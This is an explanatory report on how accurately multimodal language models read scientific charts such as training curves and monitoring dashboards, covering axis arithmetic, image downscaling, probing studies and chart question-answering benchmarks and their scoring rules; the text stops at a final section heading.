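# How reliably multimodal models read scientific charts, and what that means for AI-assisted oversight

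## Charts, the models that read them, and the overseers who rely on them

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images as well as text and replies in text. People use such models to read charts, some of which are used to supervise other AI systems. These include plots of a training run's progress, dashboards for deployed systems, and coloured maps of what influenced a model's output. Typically, an engineer responsible for a training run gives a model a page of plots, asks what is happening, and stops the run or changes its settings based on the answer.

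Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMZero*, built a system at Amazon that works this way, with software replacing the engineer. It tunes reinforcement learning, training in which a model earns a numerical reward for good answers. A language model receives plots of each training measure and text summaries of the same run, writes a diagnosis, and proposes new settings. In one run, on music theory questions, it wrote that the validation score (measured on questions outside the training set) had been "stuck at 0.67 since step 25", against an earlier best of 0.70. It added that the KL loss, which measures drift from a reference version of the model, had climbed from 0.001 to 0.012. The system loosened five settings together, and the validation score rose from 67.2% to 83.0%.

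That paragraph evidently helped. But the model had the measures as text as well as in plots, so the paragraph alone does not show which numbers it read from the plots. Every 15 minutes, another component looked at plots of each live run overlaid on the best finished run and answered "continue" or "stop". Across four tasks, it ended 62.1% of training phases early. A wrong stop is hard to catch because nobody sees the rest of the curve. *AI Training Manager* (2026) describes a similar setup in which a language model monitors structured evidence from a live run and picks interventions from a restricted set.

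### What AI-assisted oversight means

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system sufficiently. People monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. The definition allows for technological support, which in AI-assisted oversight is itself an AI. The overseer, the person or team responsible for noticing and acting on problems, relies partly on an AI's reading or summary of the evidence. LLMZero falls outside the definition because no person acts on the diagnosis, but the reading step is the same.

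Overseers delegate reading to models because it takes too long. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of language models applied to system logs, gives this as the reason engineers want summaries for shift handovers and incident reports. The essay *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding* argues more broadly that people still supervise AI mostly by hand, perhaps with an off-the-shelf assistant, and that this does not scale.

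Researchers also use the broader term "scalable oversight". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of using limited human oversight effectively to align the training of AI models. Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the problem of overseeing an AI that may be better than its human supervisors at most of what a task requires. Asking a model to read a plot fits the 2016 definition well and the 2022 one poorly. Overseers ask for summaries because they lack time. With an hour to spare, they could usually read the plots unaided or open the log behind them, so most errors in a summary are detectable in principle.

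### What a chart encodes

A chart represents numbers as visible properties of marks. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, ranked ten of these properties by how accurately people can read numbers from them. Position along a common scale came first and position on scales that do not line up came second. Length, direction and angle tied for third, followed by area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation. Later crowdsourced experiments by Heer and Bostock largely reproduced the ranking, according to Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends*.

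A single chart often mixes these properties. On a plot of training and validation loss, the height of each line is a position, but the gap between the lines is a length, which people judge less accurately. Engineers watch that gap for signs that the model is memorising its training data. The ranking describes human readers, and a model's accuracy may not follow the same order.

Position comes with exact arithmetic. D3's *Linear scales*, a manual page for a JavaScript charting library, gives the drawing rule as a straight line: the pixel equals m times the value, plus b. Reading a chart reverses the rule. Take two points on the axis with known values, usually labelled ticks, with value v1 at pixel p1 and value v2 at pixel p2. A mark at pixel p then has the value

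v = v1 + (v2 − v1)(p − p1)/(p2 − p1)

The fraction (p − p1)/(p2 − p1) is how far along the axis the mark sits. In D3's example, the axis runs from 10 to 130 over 960 pixels. A mark at pixel 320 is a third of the way along, so its value is 10 + 120/3 = 50.

On a logarithmic axis equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the straight-line rule applies to the logarithm of the value:

log v = log v1 + (log v2 − log v1)(p − p1)/(p2 − p1)

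Undoing the logarithm gives

v = v1(v2/v1)^((p − p1)/(p2 − p1))

On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 100, a mark halfway along has the value 10, but a reader who took the axis for linear would report 50.5. Small errors in position also have different effects on the two kinds of axis. A ten-pixel error on D3's linear axis shifts the reading by 1.25 units wherever it occurs. On a logarithmic axis of the same length running from 1 to 100, it shifts the reading by about 5% of the value, which is 0.05 near the bottom and about 5 near the top. D3's *Logarithmic scales* warns that a logarithmic axis cannot include zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the axis cannot show a reward that starts positive and turns negative.

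People who recover numbers from published charts do this arithmetic with software. WebPlotDigitizer's *Digitize Charts*, the manual for one such tool, tells the user to click two known points on each axis, enter their values and state the type of scale. It also advises choosing points far apart, and the linear formula shows why. Suppose a user reading D3's axis places the upper reference point one pixel too far along. If the two points are at the ends of the axis, a reading at the far end is off by about 0.12. If they are only 96 pixels apart, the same slip makes that error about 1.2.

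Values are harder to recover from colour than from position. The D3 charting library can map the numbers 10 to 100 onto a blend from brown to steel blue, but its built-in inverse works only for numeric outputs such as positions and returns "not a number" for a colour. A reader who wants the value of a coloured cell has to match its shade against the colour bar beside the plot.

### What the model does, and which charts it gets

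*Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (Dong and Crisan, 2025) gives an example in which a person supplies a histogram of taxi trips and asks which distance customers travelled most, and the model answers "40 km". One part of the model encodes the image and another generates the words. The model can generate an answer without applying either axis formula.

A model also has to match a chart's graphics to its text. It can't interpret a blue line without linking it to the right legend entry and axis title. In *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding*, Yi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attribute some misinterpretations to a failure to make these links. They treat trends, cycles and anomalies as a separate difficulty, because no single mark or label shows them.

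Supervising an AI system produces several sorts of chart. Some appear on dashboards, which are screens of charts and figures about a system in use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources on what teams monitor. Their concerns include drift (live data moving away from the data the model learned from), falling predictive performance, shifts in which inputs drive the output, error rates, delays and cost. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, teams also watch for loops, invalid tool calls and half-finished work. Teams need to monitor these things because a system can keep returning well-formed answers, with no error message, while their quality declines. When something looks wrong, teams may repair the data, return to an earlier model, retrain, or restrict what the system can do. According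 to the review, software already does much of the detecting and reporting, while people still do a large part of the investigating and responding. An AI summary of a dashboard is used at the point where software hands the work over to people.

A training curve plots a measure, most commonly the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce), against training steps. In reinforcement learning, the reward matters as much as the loss. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) describes curves that range from smooth losses to noisy rewards. Engineers look for a plateau, a sudden divergence or a widening gap between curves, and decide whether to let the run continue.

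An attribution heatmap uses colour to show how much each part of an input is estimated to have contributed to a model's output. An overseer might use one to check that a system for reading medical scans responds to the tissue and ignores a label in the corner. Dong and Crisan made these heatmaps for models answering questions about charts. They got a different map for each layer of the model and each word of the input, and they concede that interpreting the results "can be more of an art than a science". Because the values in a heatmap are estimates, an overseer who reads the colours correctly also needs to check whether those estimates are accurate.

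### Four things a summary can get wrong

In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*, Lundgard and Satyanarayan (2021) sorted 2,147 sentences describing 50 charts by whether they named the chart's parts (such as its title and axes), reported statistics, described overall patterns, or supplied context and explanation. Pattern sentences were the largest group, at 42.9%. Anyone with the chart's specification and underlying data can check a sentence about parts or statistics, but patterns and explanations depend more on who is looking. The same categories could be used to sort errors in an AI summary, with one more category for omissions.

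A summary can get a value wrong. For example, if the validation score in the music theory run had been 0.76, the reported 0.67 would have been a simple misreading, and a quick check of the log would have revealed the error.

A model can get a pattern wrong even when every value it quotes is right. "Stuck" and "steadily increasing" describe a whole stretch of a curve, and correct values for the first and last points don't rule out a spike in the middle. Reda and colleagues argue that people seldom look at a plot to recover single values and instead look at its overall shape. Cleveland and McGill had already granted that tables would be better if precise numbers were the only goal. An overseer who asks for a summary of a plot is usually asking about its shape, and checking a few numbers will not verify the model's description of it.

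A summary can also report the wrong things. In another LLMZero run, on science questions, a change of settings made the entropy (roughly, the variety in the model's outputs) collapse to about 0.2, well below the healthy range of 0.7 to 0.8. The validation score kept rising slightly while performance on a hidden test fell. A summary that reported only the validation score would have been accurate but falsely reassuring. The system detected the collapse because it also monitored entropy. Omissions like this are probably the hardest errors for an overseer to notice, since no sentence in the summary is false. What a summary should include also depends on the reader. When Lundgard and Satyanarayan asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank descriptions by usefulness, the two groups disagreed sharply about sentences on chart parts and sentences on context.

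Finally, the conclusion can be wrong. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that similar changes in reward or entropy during reinforcement learning can have different causes, so spotting an odd curve does not establish what to change. In the music theory run, for example, before the diagnosis that helped, the same system noted fast early learning and tightened five settings to stabilise it. The validation score then fell from 70.0% to 67.2%.

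Labels can mislead in the same way. Fang and colleagues report that language models routinely confuse two measures with similar names, one concerning limits on how far each training update can go and the other counting answers cut off for length. The helpful diagnosis was based on reading a fall in clip ratio from 0.11 to 0.04 as a sign that updates had become more cautious. On a plot of the other measure, the same fall would have meant that fewer answers were cut off. Fang and colleagues now give the model a written description of each measure.

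### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of readings that are right. An overseer also needs to know whether the model would give the same reading again, and whether it gives any sign when it is likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four parts, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability of failure, and limits on how severe failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also lists properties that average accuracy does not capture.

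Two hypothetical models can both be 80% accurate on 100 charts but differ in consistency. Model A always reads the same 80 correctly and always fails on the other 20. Model B has an 80% chance of reading each chart correctly, independently on each attempt. With three attempts per chart, A reads 80 charts correctly every time, while B does so for about 51, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the task's success rate, and averaging over tasks. Over many runs, A scores 1 and B scores 0.36.

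A's higher score does not make it safer to rely on, because A can give the same wrong answer every time. An overseer can catch many of B's errors by repeating the question and looking for disagreement, but has to know in advance which charts A fails on.

The overseer is better off if the model flags what it cannot read, such as a label that is too small or a line hidden behind another. Suppose a model would misread 20 charts in 100 but flags 15 of those 20 as unreadable. The overseer checks those 15 by hand and is left with 5 errors among the other 85 readings. A model that guesses instead of flagging leaves 20 unmarked errors among 100 readings. The guessing model could still score slightly higher on accuracy, because a guess is occasionally right and a flagged chart never counts as a correct reading.

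The severity of chart-reading errors needs to be assessed separately from their frequency. Reading 0.67 as 0.68 rarely matters, but calling a collapsing training run healthy may waste days of computing or let a faulty model pass review. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because a system can have an excellent average despite a rare, severe failure.

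## How a model turns a plot into numbers

A model turns the pixels of a plot into a sentence about it in five steps. Software shrinks the image if it exceeds the model's size limit, then cuts it into patches, small squares of pixels that the model treats as units. A vision encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. An adapter converts the vectors into a form usable by the language part of the model, which then writes an answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one). Detail can be lost at any step, and the remedy depends on which step lost it. For example, a larger screenshot helps only with detail lost in the shrinking.

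### What shrinking costs

Providers cap the size of the image that reaches the model. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes two tiers of Claude models. On the standard tier, neither side of an image may exceed 1,568 pixels, and the image may use at most 1,568 visual tokens, each covering 28 × 28 pixels. The high-resolution tier allows 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 tokens. An older Anthropic guide describes only one set of limits, under which software scaled down any image with a side longer than 1,568 pixels or more than about 1,600 tokens. A 1920 × 1080 dashboard screenshot shrinks to 1456 × 819 on the standard tier. By Anthropic's formula, a 3840 × 2160 screenshot shrinks to the same size on that tier and to 2576 × 1449 on the high-resolution tier. The user gets no warning unless the developer has set oversized images to trigger an error.

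OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail, but the level named "high" can still shrink a large image considerably. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000 × 6000 image on GPT-5.6 comes to 35,344 patches at "original" detail. The request fails because this is above OpenAI's limit of 30,000 patches per image. At "high" detail, the image shrinks to 2,500 patches. The counts imply patches 32 pixels wide, since 6000/32 rounds up to 188 and 188² is 35,344. The shrunken image is therefore about 1,600 pixels across and has roughly 7% as many pixels as the original. OpenAI recommends "high" only for tasks that need neither the original resolution nor precise coordinates, and reading values off a large page of plots needs both.

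Suppose one panel of a dashboard has a vertical axis running from 0 to 10 over 400 pixels. If the software shrinks the image by half, the axis covers 200 pixels and each pixel represents 0.05 units. A patch 14 pixels high, a common size, then spans 0.7 units. If the same 200 pixels instead showed a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 1, each of the four decades would get 50 pixels. An error of 14 pixels would then be 0.28 of a decade, which changes the value by a factor of 10^0.28, or about 1.9. A model that placed a loss of 0.010 one patch too high would report 0.019.

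Shrinking the image also blends neighbouring pixels, and no later step can restore the detail this removes. A spike one pixel wide fades towards the background, and two lines a pixel apart can merge.

Lower image resolution seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary chart questions. In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) redrew charts from ChartMuseum, a public test of chart question answering, and shrank the images. Across five GPT models, average accuracy on 142 questions fell from 53.5% at full size to 51.1% at half the width and height. GPT-5.4 had the largest drop, from 71.8% to 66.2%, or eight questions. These were clean images with one chart each. Accuracy would probably fall more on a dashboard with a dozen panels, because each panel starts with fewer pixels.

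### From patches to words

A patch's vector can record where inside the patch a line runs, so patch size does not by itself limit a model's precision. A 14 × 14 patch holds 588 colour values (three per pixel), and the encoder in Meta's LLaMA-3.2 describes each patch with 1,280 numbers, which leaves room for that detail. Many models then merge four neighbouring patches into one visual token, so each token covers four times the area.

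Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint*, trained a model to recover the finer position. To point at something, the model picks a visual token covering 28 × 28 pixels, then one of the four patches inside it, then one of nine cells inside that patch. Each cell is about 4.7 pixels wide, which is 0.23 units on the halved axis above instead of 0.7, or a factor of 1.24 on the logarithmic axis instead of 1.9. The model can still pick the wrong cell. On PointBench, a test of pointing in images, it scored 70.7%, against 89.1% for people.

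Most models lack these pointing steps and have to express a position in words or digits. Some models insert the adapter's visual vectors into the prompt as extra tokens alongside the question. LLaMA-3.2 keeps them separate from the prompt, and every fourth layer of its language part takes them as input. In both designs, the language part has to match a line to its legend entry, find the right point on the line, compare that point with the tick labels and write a number.

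### FUGU, a test with very simple plots

*Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these steps fails. Its test, FUGU, has 3,968 questions on 768 scatter plots. Each plot shows 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points on a white background, with both axes labelled from 0 to 8. Points have whole-number coordinates and never overlap, and each has its own combination of shape and colour. The questions ask how many points there are, where a given point is, how far apart two points are, which point is highest, lowest, furthest left or furthest right, and what the average position of the points is.

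The main experiments used three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3. All three always counted correctly when a plot had one point and never did when it had sixteen. When asked to list the coordinates of every point, LLaMA-3.2 was 91% accurate on the simplest plots and 20% accurate on the most crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy peaked at 60% and also fell to 20%. InternVL3 stayed close to perfect on this task, although it could not count the same points.

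To test whether listing the coordinates correctly was the obstacle, the researchers wrote the correct ones into the start of the model's reasoning. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially, whereas starting from their own lists had helped them only a little or made them worse. InternVL3 changed little, as expected, since it already lists coordinates well. The models still made mistakes with correct coordinates. For example, LLaMA-3.2 did not improve on distances, where it chose the right formula but probably miscalculated the squares and square roots.

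The result reversed on plots of 16 to 128 points, where supplying correct coordinates generally made the answers worse. These questions were about the whole pattern: whether the correlation exceeded 0.5, which cluster a point belonged to, which type of curve fitted best, and which point was the outlier. Asking whether a training curve has reached a plateau is more like these questions than like reading off one point, so a pasted list of numbers may not help small models, at least, to judge the shape of a curve.

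### Looking inside the model

A model may give a wrong answer because the encoder lost a point's position or because the language part failed to use it. Wrong answers alone don't show which happened, so Tartaglini and colleagues used two techniques to find out.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors. It computes a weighted sum of a vector's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If a probe can predict the red square's coordinates on new plots, the vectors contain those coordinates in an easily readable form, though the model may not use them. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 16 objects at each layer on 1,200 images, and tested it on 400 others with coordinate combinations that were not in the training images. In all three vision encoders, the probes were 100% accurate,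 even for models that often gave wrong coordinates. In the language part, probe accuracy dropped sharply for LLaVA-OneVision, recovered only partly for LLaMA-3.2 and stayed fairly high for InternVL3.

Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information. The researchers ran a model on two plots with the same question, then copied the encoder's vectors for the patches containing data points from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer changes to the one that fits the first plot, the answer depends on those vectors. Copying the vectors at the encoder's input changed the answer every time. In deeper layers it worked less often, and copying the vectors for all patches worked better than copying only those for the data-point patches or only those for the rest. By then the encoder had spread information about the points across the image, including into the vectors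 for patches that showed only background.

Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the main loss occurs in the hand-off from vision to language. The probe results support this only for coarse positions. LLaMA-3.2's encoder takes images 560 pixels wide, so neighbouring whole numbers on a FUGU axis are up to 70 pixels, or five patches, apart. A perfect probe score means the encoder kept each point's position to the nearest tick. FUGU did not test the much finer detail needed to tell 0.67 from 0.70 on a validation curve.

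### Does later work agree?

Research from 2026 also finds that models often hold information they fail to use, but places the loss at a later stage. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows, mainly with the open model Qwen3-VL 8B. When asked which way an arrow pointed, the model was right 53.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes could still recover the direction from the model's internal vectors more often than chance. This is weaker evidence than FUGU's perfect scores, because Yoshida and colleagues counted any result above chance as a success and used the best-scoring position in each layer.

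Yoshida and colleagues also found that probe accuracy barely changed between the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the language part, so the adapter lost little information. The apparent conflict with FUGU may come from where each team placed its probes. In the language part, Tartaglini and colleagues probed the vectors of the words in the question, while Yoshida and colleagues also probed the vectors of the image patches. Both results make sense if the information passes through the adapter intact and then fails to reach the word vectors.

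*Encoded but Not Routed* (Kumar, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. The experiment took 162 claims from scientific papers and presented the evidence for each as a table and as several kinds of chart. Three open models judged whether the evidence supported each claim. On basic bar charts, InternVL3-8B was right 56.2% of the time, while a probe applied to the average of the model's vectors over the whole input was right 82.7% of the time. Probes on the last position, where the model starts its answer, did worse on charts than on tables. At that position, the two Qwen models gave the image very little attention. InternVL3-8B gave the image almost a proportionate share of attention but still failed to use it.

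The difference affected whether a common piece of advice worked. Having the model describe the chart before answering helped InternVL3-8B but hurt both Qwen models. Kumar and colleagues note that their evidence is correlational and that they could not examine closed models.

Training experiments give more direct evidence. In *ChartProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) trained three open models on simple questions about bar charts, such as how many bars there were or which was tallest, without changing the vision encoders. InternVL-3.5-8B's score on such questions rose from 36.8% to 85.9%. Since its encoder hadn't changed, it must already have been supplying most of what the model needed. The models also improved on harder questions not included in the training.

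Encoders also cause some of the errors, however. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, ran a similar experiment with CLIP, an older encoder that takes images only 336 pixels wide. Training one model on charts while leaving CLIP unchanged raised its average score on chart tests from 25.9% to 53.2%. Replacing CLIP with a version trained on charts raised the score to 56.0%. Most of that model's gain came from better use of the existing vectors, and a smaller part came from better vectors.

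### The pull of expectation

A model can also have the right answer internally but give a familiar one instead. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 197 pairs of pictures in which an edit changes a count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal picture correctly, it gave the same number for the edited one.

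In about half of the cases where the model gave the familiar number, a probe on a middle layer had put more than 50% probability on the true count. Later layers then shifted towards the familiar number. The researchers also copied the model's internal state from its run on the edited picture into its run on the normal one. Copying from early or middle layers had little effect on the answer scores, but copying from the 27th layer onwards clearly shifted them towards the edited count. Visual information began to influence the answer only in the late layers, where it competed with the model's expectations about such pictures.

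Charts, too, often have predictable shapes. Loss curves usually fall and then flatten, so a model could write "the loss decreases steadily and levels off" from the axis labels alone and usually be right. That description would be wrong for the unusual runs that an overseer most needs to hear about.

Jiang and colleagues changed the data behind published charts, kept the questions the same, and measured how often models repeated their old answers on charts they had originally read correctly. Closed models repeated the old answer, now wrong, on 0.5% of these altered charts in the easiest of three tests and on 9.4% in the hardest. For open models, the range was 2.3% to 15.8%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still named television as the longest-lasting pastime after the edit had made that false.

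Expectation may not explain all the repeated answers in these figures. Some repeats are coincidences, because a question with few possible answers has few possible wrong ones, and others may be misreadings. Models switched to a new wrong answer more often than they repeated one, and closed models switched this way on 6.6% to 32.7% of altered charts. The test also uses published charts, which a model may have seen in training. A model cannot have memorised a training run that finished last night, but it can still expect that run to look like others.

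### What carries over to the strongest models

Researchers outside the companies that build closed models can't probe them, so they have to rely on the models' answers. Tartaglini and colleagues tested several of these models on FUGU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over plots with different numbers of points. The last column averages the four tasks about whole patterns.

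| Model | Position | Count | Extreme point | Distance | Mean | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 11B | 63.9 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 56.6 | 43.5 | 52.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 41.9 | 65.8 | 66.3 | 33.8 | 52.5 | 62.4 |
| InternVL3 14B | 91.5 | 63.9 | 80.5 | 69.7 | 22.0 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3 14B, trained on FUGU tasks | 99.2 | 100.0 | 88.5 | 87.7 | 93.3 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 69.6 | 99.8 | 19.7 | 84.7 |
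| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 99.5 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 81.6 | 83.8 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced, had already nearly solved the counting and position tasks. The drop from 100% to 0% is therefore weak evidence about the best current models. GPT-5 scored 19.7% on averages, which is odd given that its coordinates were nearly perfect. If the study's limit of 1,000 tokens per answer also applied to GPT-5, some of its answers may have been cut off.

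Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the failures reflect fundamental limits in how these models are built, partly because training on 100,000 examples did not bring any of the three open models to a perfect score. That is hard to accept for simple readings, since the table shows InternVL3 reaching 100% on counting and 99.2% on position with the same architecture. The models improved less at judging patterns. On the yes-or-no question of whether a correlation exceeded 0.5, GPT-5 was right 82.9% of the time and LLaMA-3.2 was right 74.6%.

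An older closed model did benefit in the same way from being given visual information. *CURV* (2026) describes a trial of GPT-4o on 60 questions about charts from scientific papers. The model answered 26 correctly from the image alone and 37 when people wrote out the relevant visual information for it. When it also reasoned step by step before answering, it got 52 right. GPT-4o evidently failed to get some of what it needed from the image, but the trial cannot show whether its encoder missed those details or its language part ignored them.

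## How chart reading is tested and scored

For each question in a chart question answering test, a model receives a chart image and the written question, and a grader compares the model's reply with a stored answer. Since 2017, researchers have built a series of these tests, mostly to fix faults in earlier ones. To interpret a score, an overseer needs to know what the charts and questions were like and how far an answer could be from the stored one and still count as correct.

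### From synthetic charts to published ones

*FigureQA* (Kahou, Michalski and colleagues, 2017) contains over a million yes-or-no questions about more than 100,000 line plots, bar charts and pie charts generated from invented numbers. The questions follow 15 templates about features such as maximum values and whether lines cross. Yes and no are equally common answers, so a model that ignored the image would still be right about half the time.

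*DVQA* (2018) covered only bar charts, but its answers were not limited to yes or no. Bars often have labels specific to one chart, such as "Jan-Apr". Systems that answered questions about pictures typically chose from a fixed list of words, so they could not produce a label missing from the list. DVQA's charts looked much alike, as did FigureQA's. *Answering Questions about Data Visualizations using Efficient Bimodal Fusion* (2019) points out that one plotting program drew all of DVQA's charts and another drew all of FigureQA's.

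Models built for these two tests took their answers from a short list or from text printed in the image. *PlotQA* (2019) added questions with numerical answers that were in neither place, such as those calculated from several values. It had 28.9 million questions on 224,377 plots of real data, but software still drew the plots and filled in the question templates.

*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) uses published charts from Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 questions about 4,804 of the charts, and a language model generated another 23,111 questions from written summaries of other charts. In a sample of 300 human-written questions, about three quarters needed at least two operations, such as finding the gap between two lines in each year and then picking the year with the widest gap.

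By 2025, leading models were scoring between 85% and 90% on ChartQA. In *ChartMuseum*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested how much of that came from reading printed text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the text on each chart without seeing the question, then answer the question from the list alone. It answered 74.1% correctly, compared with 87.4% when it had the image. Many ChartQA charts print a number on each bar or slice, so a model can copy the number without using the axis. Training curves rarely have values printed along the line, so a high ChartQA score is weak evidence that a model can read them.

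### CharXiv

*CharXiv* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) found a second weakness in the older tests. Wang and colleagues took 174 questions from FigureQA, DVQA and ChartQA and made two altered sets. One kept the charts but had new questions, and the other had similar questions about charts from scientific papers. Closed models scored about the same on all three sets, while most of the open models did much worse on the altered ones. SPHINX V2, an open model, fell the most, from 63.2% to 28.7% on the new questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the open models' training data was too similar to the tests, since these models had all trained on the training sets of DVQA and ChartQA.

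CharXiv uses charts from papers in eight subjects posted to the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and September 2023. Most figures in papers are diagrams or photographs, so a vision encoder first picked out the figures that resembled known charts. Graduate students then looked at ten candidates at a time and chose one that was a chart and looked different from those already selected. Removing near-duplicates and blurry or poorly labelled images left 2,323 charts. Many have several panels, and a single panel may combine lines with bars.

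Each chart has four descriptive questions and one reasoning question. The descriptive questions come from 19 templates and cover basics such as axis labels, the number of ticks and whether any lines cross. One of the four is deliberately unanswerable, such as a question about the colour bar of a panel that has none, and the right answer to it is "Not Applicable". A model that always gave that answer would score about 25% on the descriptive questions.

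Annotators wrote each reasoning question individually, sometimes adapting samples generated by GPT-4V. One question is which country had a marked rebound in searches for "cough, fever and sick" shortly after April. Answers may be text or numbers and need not be printed on the chart, but they can be found without specialist knowledge or the caption. In 2024, the best model, GPT-4o, answered 84.5% of the descriptive questions and 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly, compared with 92.1% and 80.5% for people.

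Wang and colleagues published the questions and answers for 1,000 charts, the validation set, and kept the answers for the other 1,323 private. They report their main results on the validation set, and later papers also report scores on it. Newer models may have seen those answers in training, so it is no longer a held-out test for them. One way around this problem is to alter the data behind each chart, as Jiang and colleagues did in Chartographer.

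### ChartQAPro and ChartMuseum

CharXiv's charts all come from scientific papers. For more variety, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) collected 1,341 charts from 99 sources for *ChartQAPro*, including 258 dashboards and 190 infographics. The 1,948 questions include multiple-choice questions, claims to mark true or false, hypothetical questions and conversations in which each question builds on the last. Some cannot be answered from the chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5% on ChartQA but only 55.8% on ChartQAPro, where people scored 85.0%. The dashboards are screenshots, so a model cannot hover over a line to see its value, as an engineer can on a live dashboard.

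Tang and colleagues built ChartMuseum to separate reading a chart's graphics from reading its text. Thirteen computer scientists wrote 1,162 questions about 928 images from 184 websites, without help from language models. Each question took about 20 minutes to write and check, and had to have at least four possible answers. A text-only experiment shows that the approach worked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.3% with the images and 15.2% with only their printed text.

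Tang and colleagues define visual reasoning as drawing a conclusion that is easier to see than to work out in words, such as noticing that two variables in a scatter plot are strongly correlated or estimating an unlabelled bar's height from the axis. Textual reasoning covers reading printed words and numbers and doing any logic or arithmetic with them. Reading "37%" off a labelled pie slice is textual, even though the label is part of an image.

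The annotators sorted the questions by the kind of reasoning they need. Of the 1,000 questions in the main test set, 510 are mainly visual, 123 are almost entirely textual, 133 need both kinds, and 234 can be answered either way. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, answered 87.8% of the textual questions and 53.3% of the visual ones correctly. People correctly answered 56 of 57 sampled visual questions.

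In a sample of 50 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got wrong, 16% involved a poor choice of method, which Tang and colleagues call a strategy error. Typically, the model tried to estimate exact values when comparing the shapes visually would have been enough.

ChartMuseum includes questions about the value of an unlabelled point only when the point lines up with a labelled tick. Every question therefore has a single right answer, and the grader does not have to decide whether an estimate is close enough. This restriction also excludes one of the most common things an overseer wants from a training curve, the loss at a given step.

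### What counts as a right answer

The simplest scoring rule is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the stored one. It works for multiple-choice questions but is too strict for most others. Two crowdworkers answered each human-written question in ChartQA, and their answers matched exactly only 61% of the time. When Masry and colleagues checked 500 questions by hand and allowed for typing errors and variants such as 86.3 and 86.33, agreement rose to 79%.

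For numbers, ChartQA uses tolerance scoring. If the true value is y and the model's answer is ŷ, the answer is right when

|y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05

An answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) still applies this rule to three tests, with a small safeguard against dividing by zero.

Because the tolerance is a percentage of the true value, it covers different distances on different parts of a linear axis. On D3's axis from 10 to 130 over 960 pixels, a reading can be 4 pixels off at the bottom and 52 at the top. If the true value is zero, as it might be for an unchanged reward, practically any error is too large. On a logarithmic axis the allowed distance is the same everywhere, but it can be very small: with 50 pixels to each factor of ten, 5% is about one pixel.

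The 5% tolerance also makes no sense for dates, since it would accept an answer about 100 years away from 2008. ChartQAPro therefore requires an exact match for years, true-or-false claims and multiple-choice answers. It keeps the tolerance for other numbers and gives partial credit for text that is nearly right.

Tolerances can also vary by question. A grading prompt in *SketchVL* (2026) for the EvoChart test requires an exact number when the question is marked as having a clear value and allows a 5% error otherwise. Its example of a pair that could fall within the tolerance is 27 and 28, which is reasonable for an estimated height but would be wrong for a count. When a question asks for several values from one plot, each can have its own tolerance, such as 0.01 for the lowest loss on a training curve and 100 steps for the point where it occurred.

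Many tests now use another model to grade replies. Wang and colleagues decided against exact matching for CharXiv because scientific charts contain many symbols that people type in different ways, such as α and "alpha". Instead, GPT-4o compares each reply with the human answer and marks it right or wrong. On 400 questions that people also graded, GPT-4o gave the same mark 98.5% of the time. This agreement is high enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but a one-point gap between two models could come from the grading.

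### What a 5% tolerance hides

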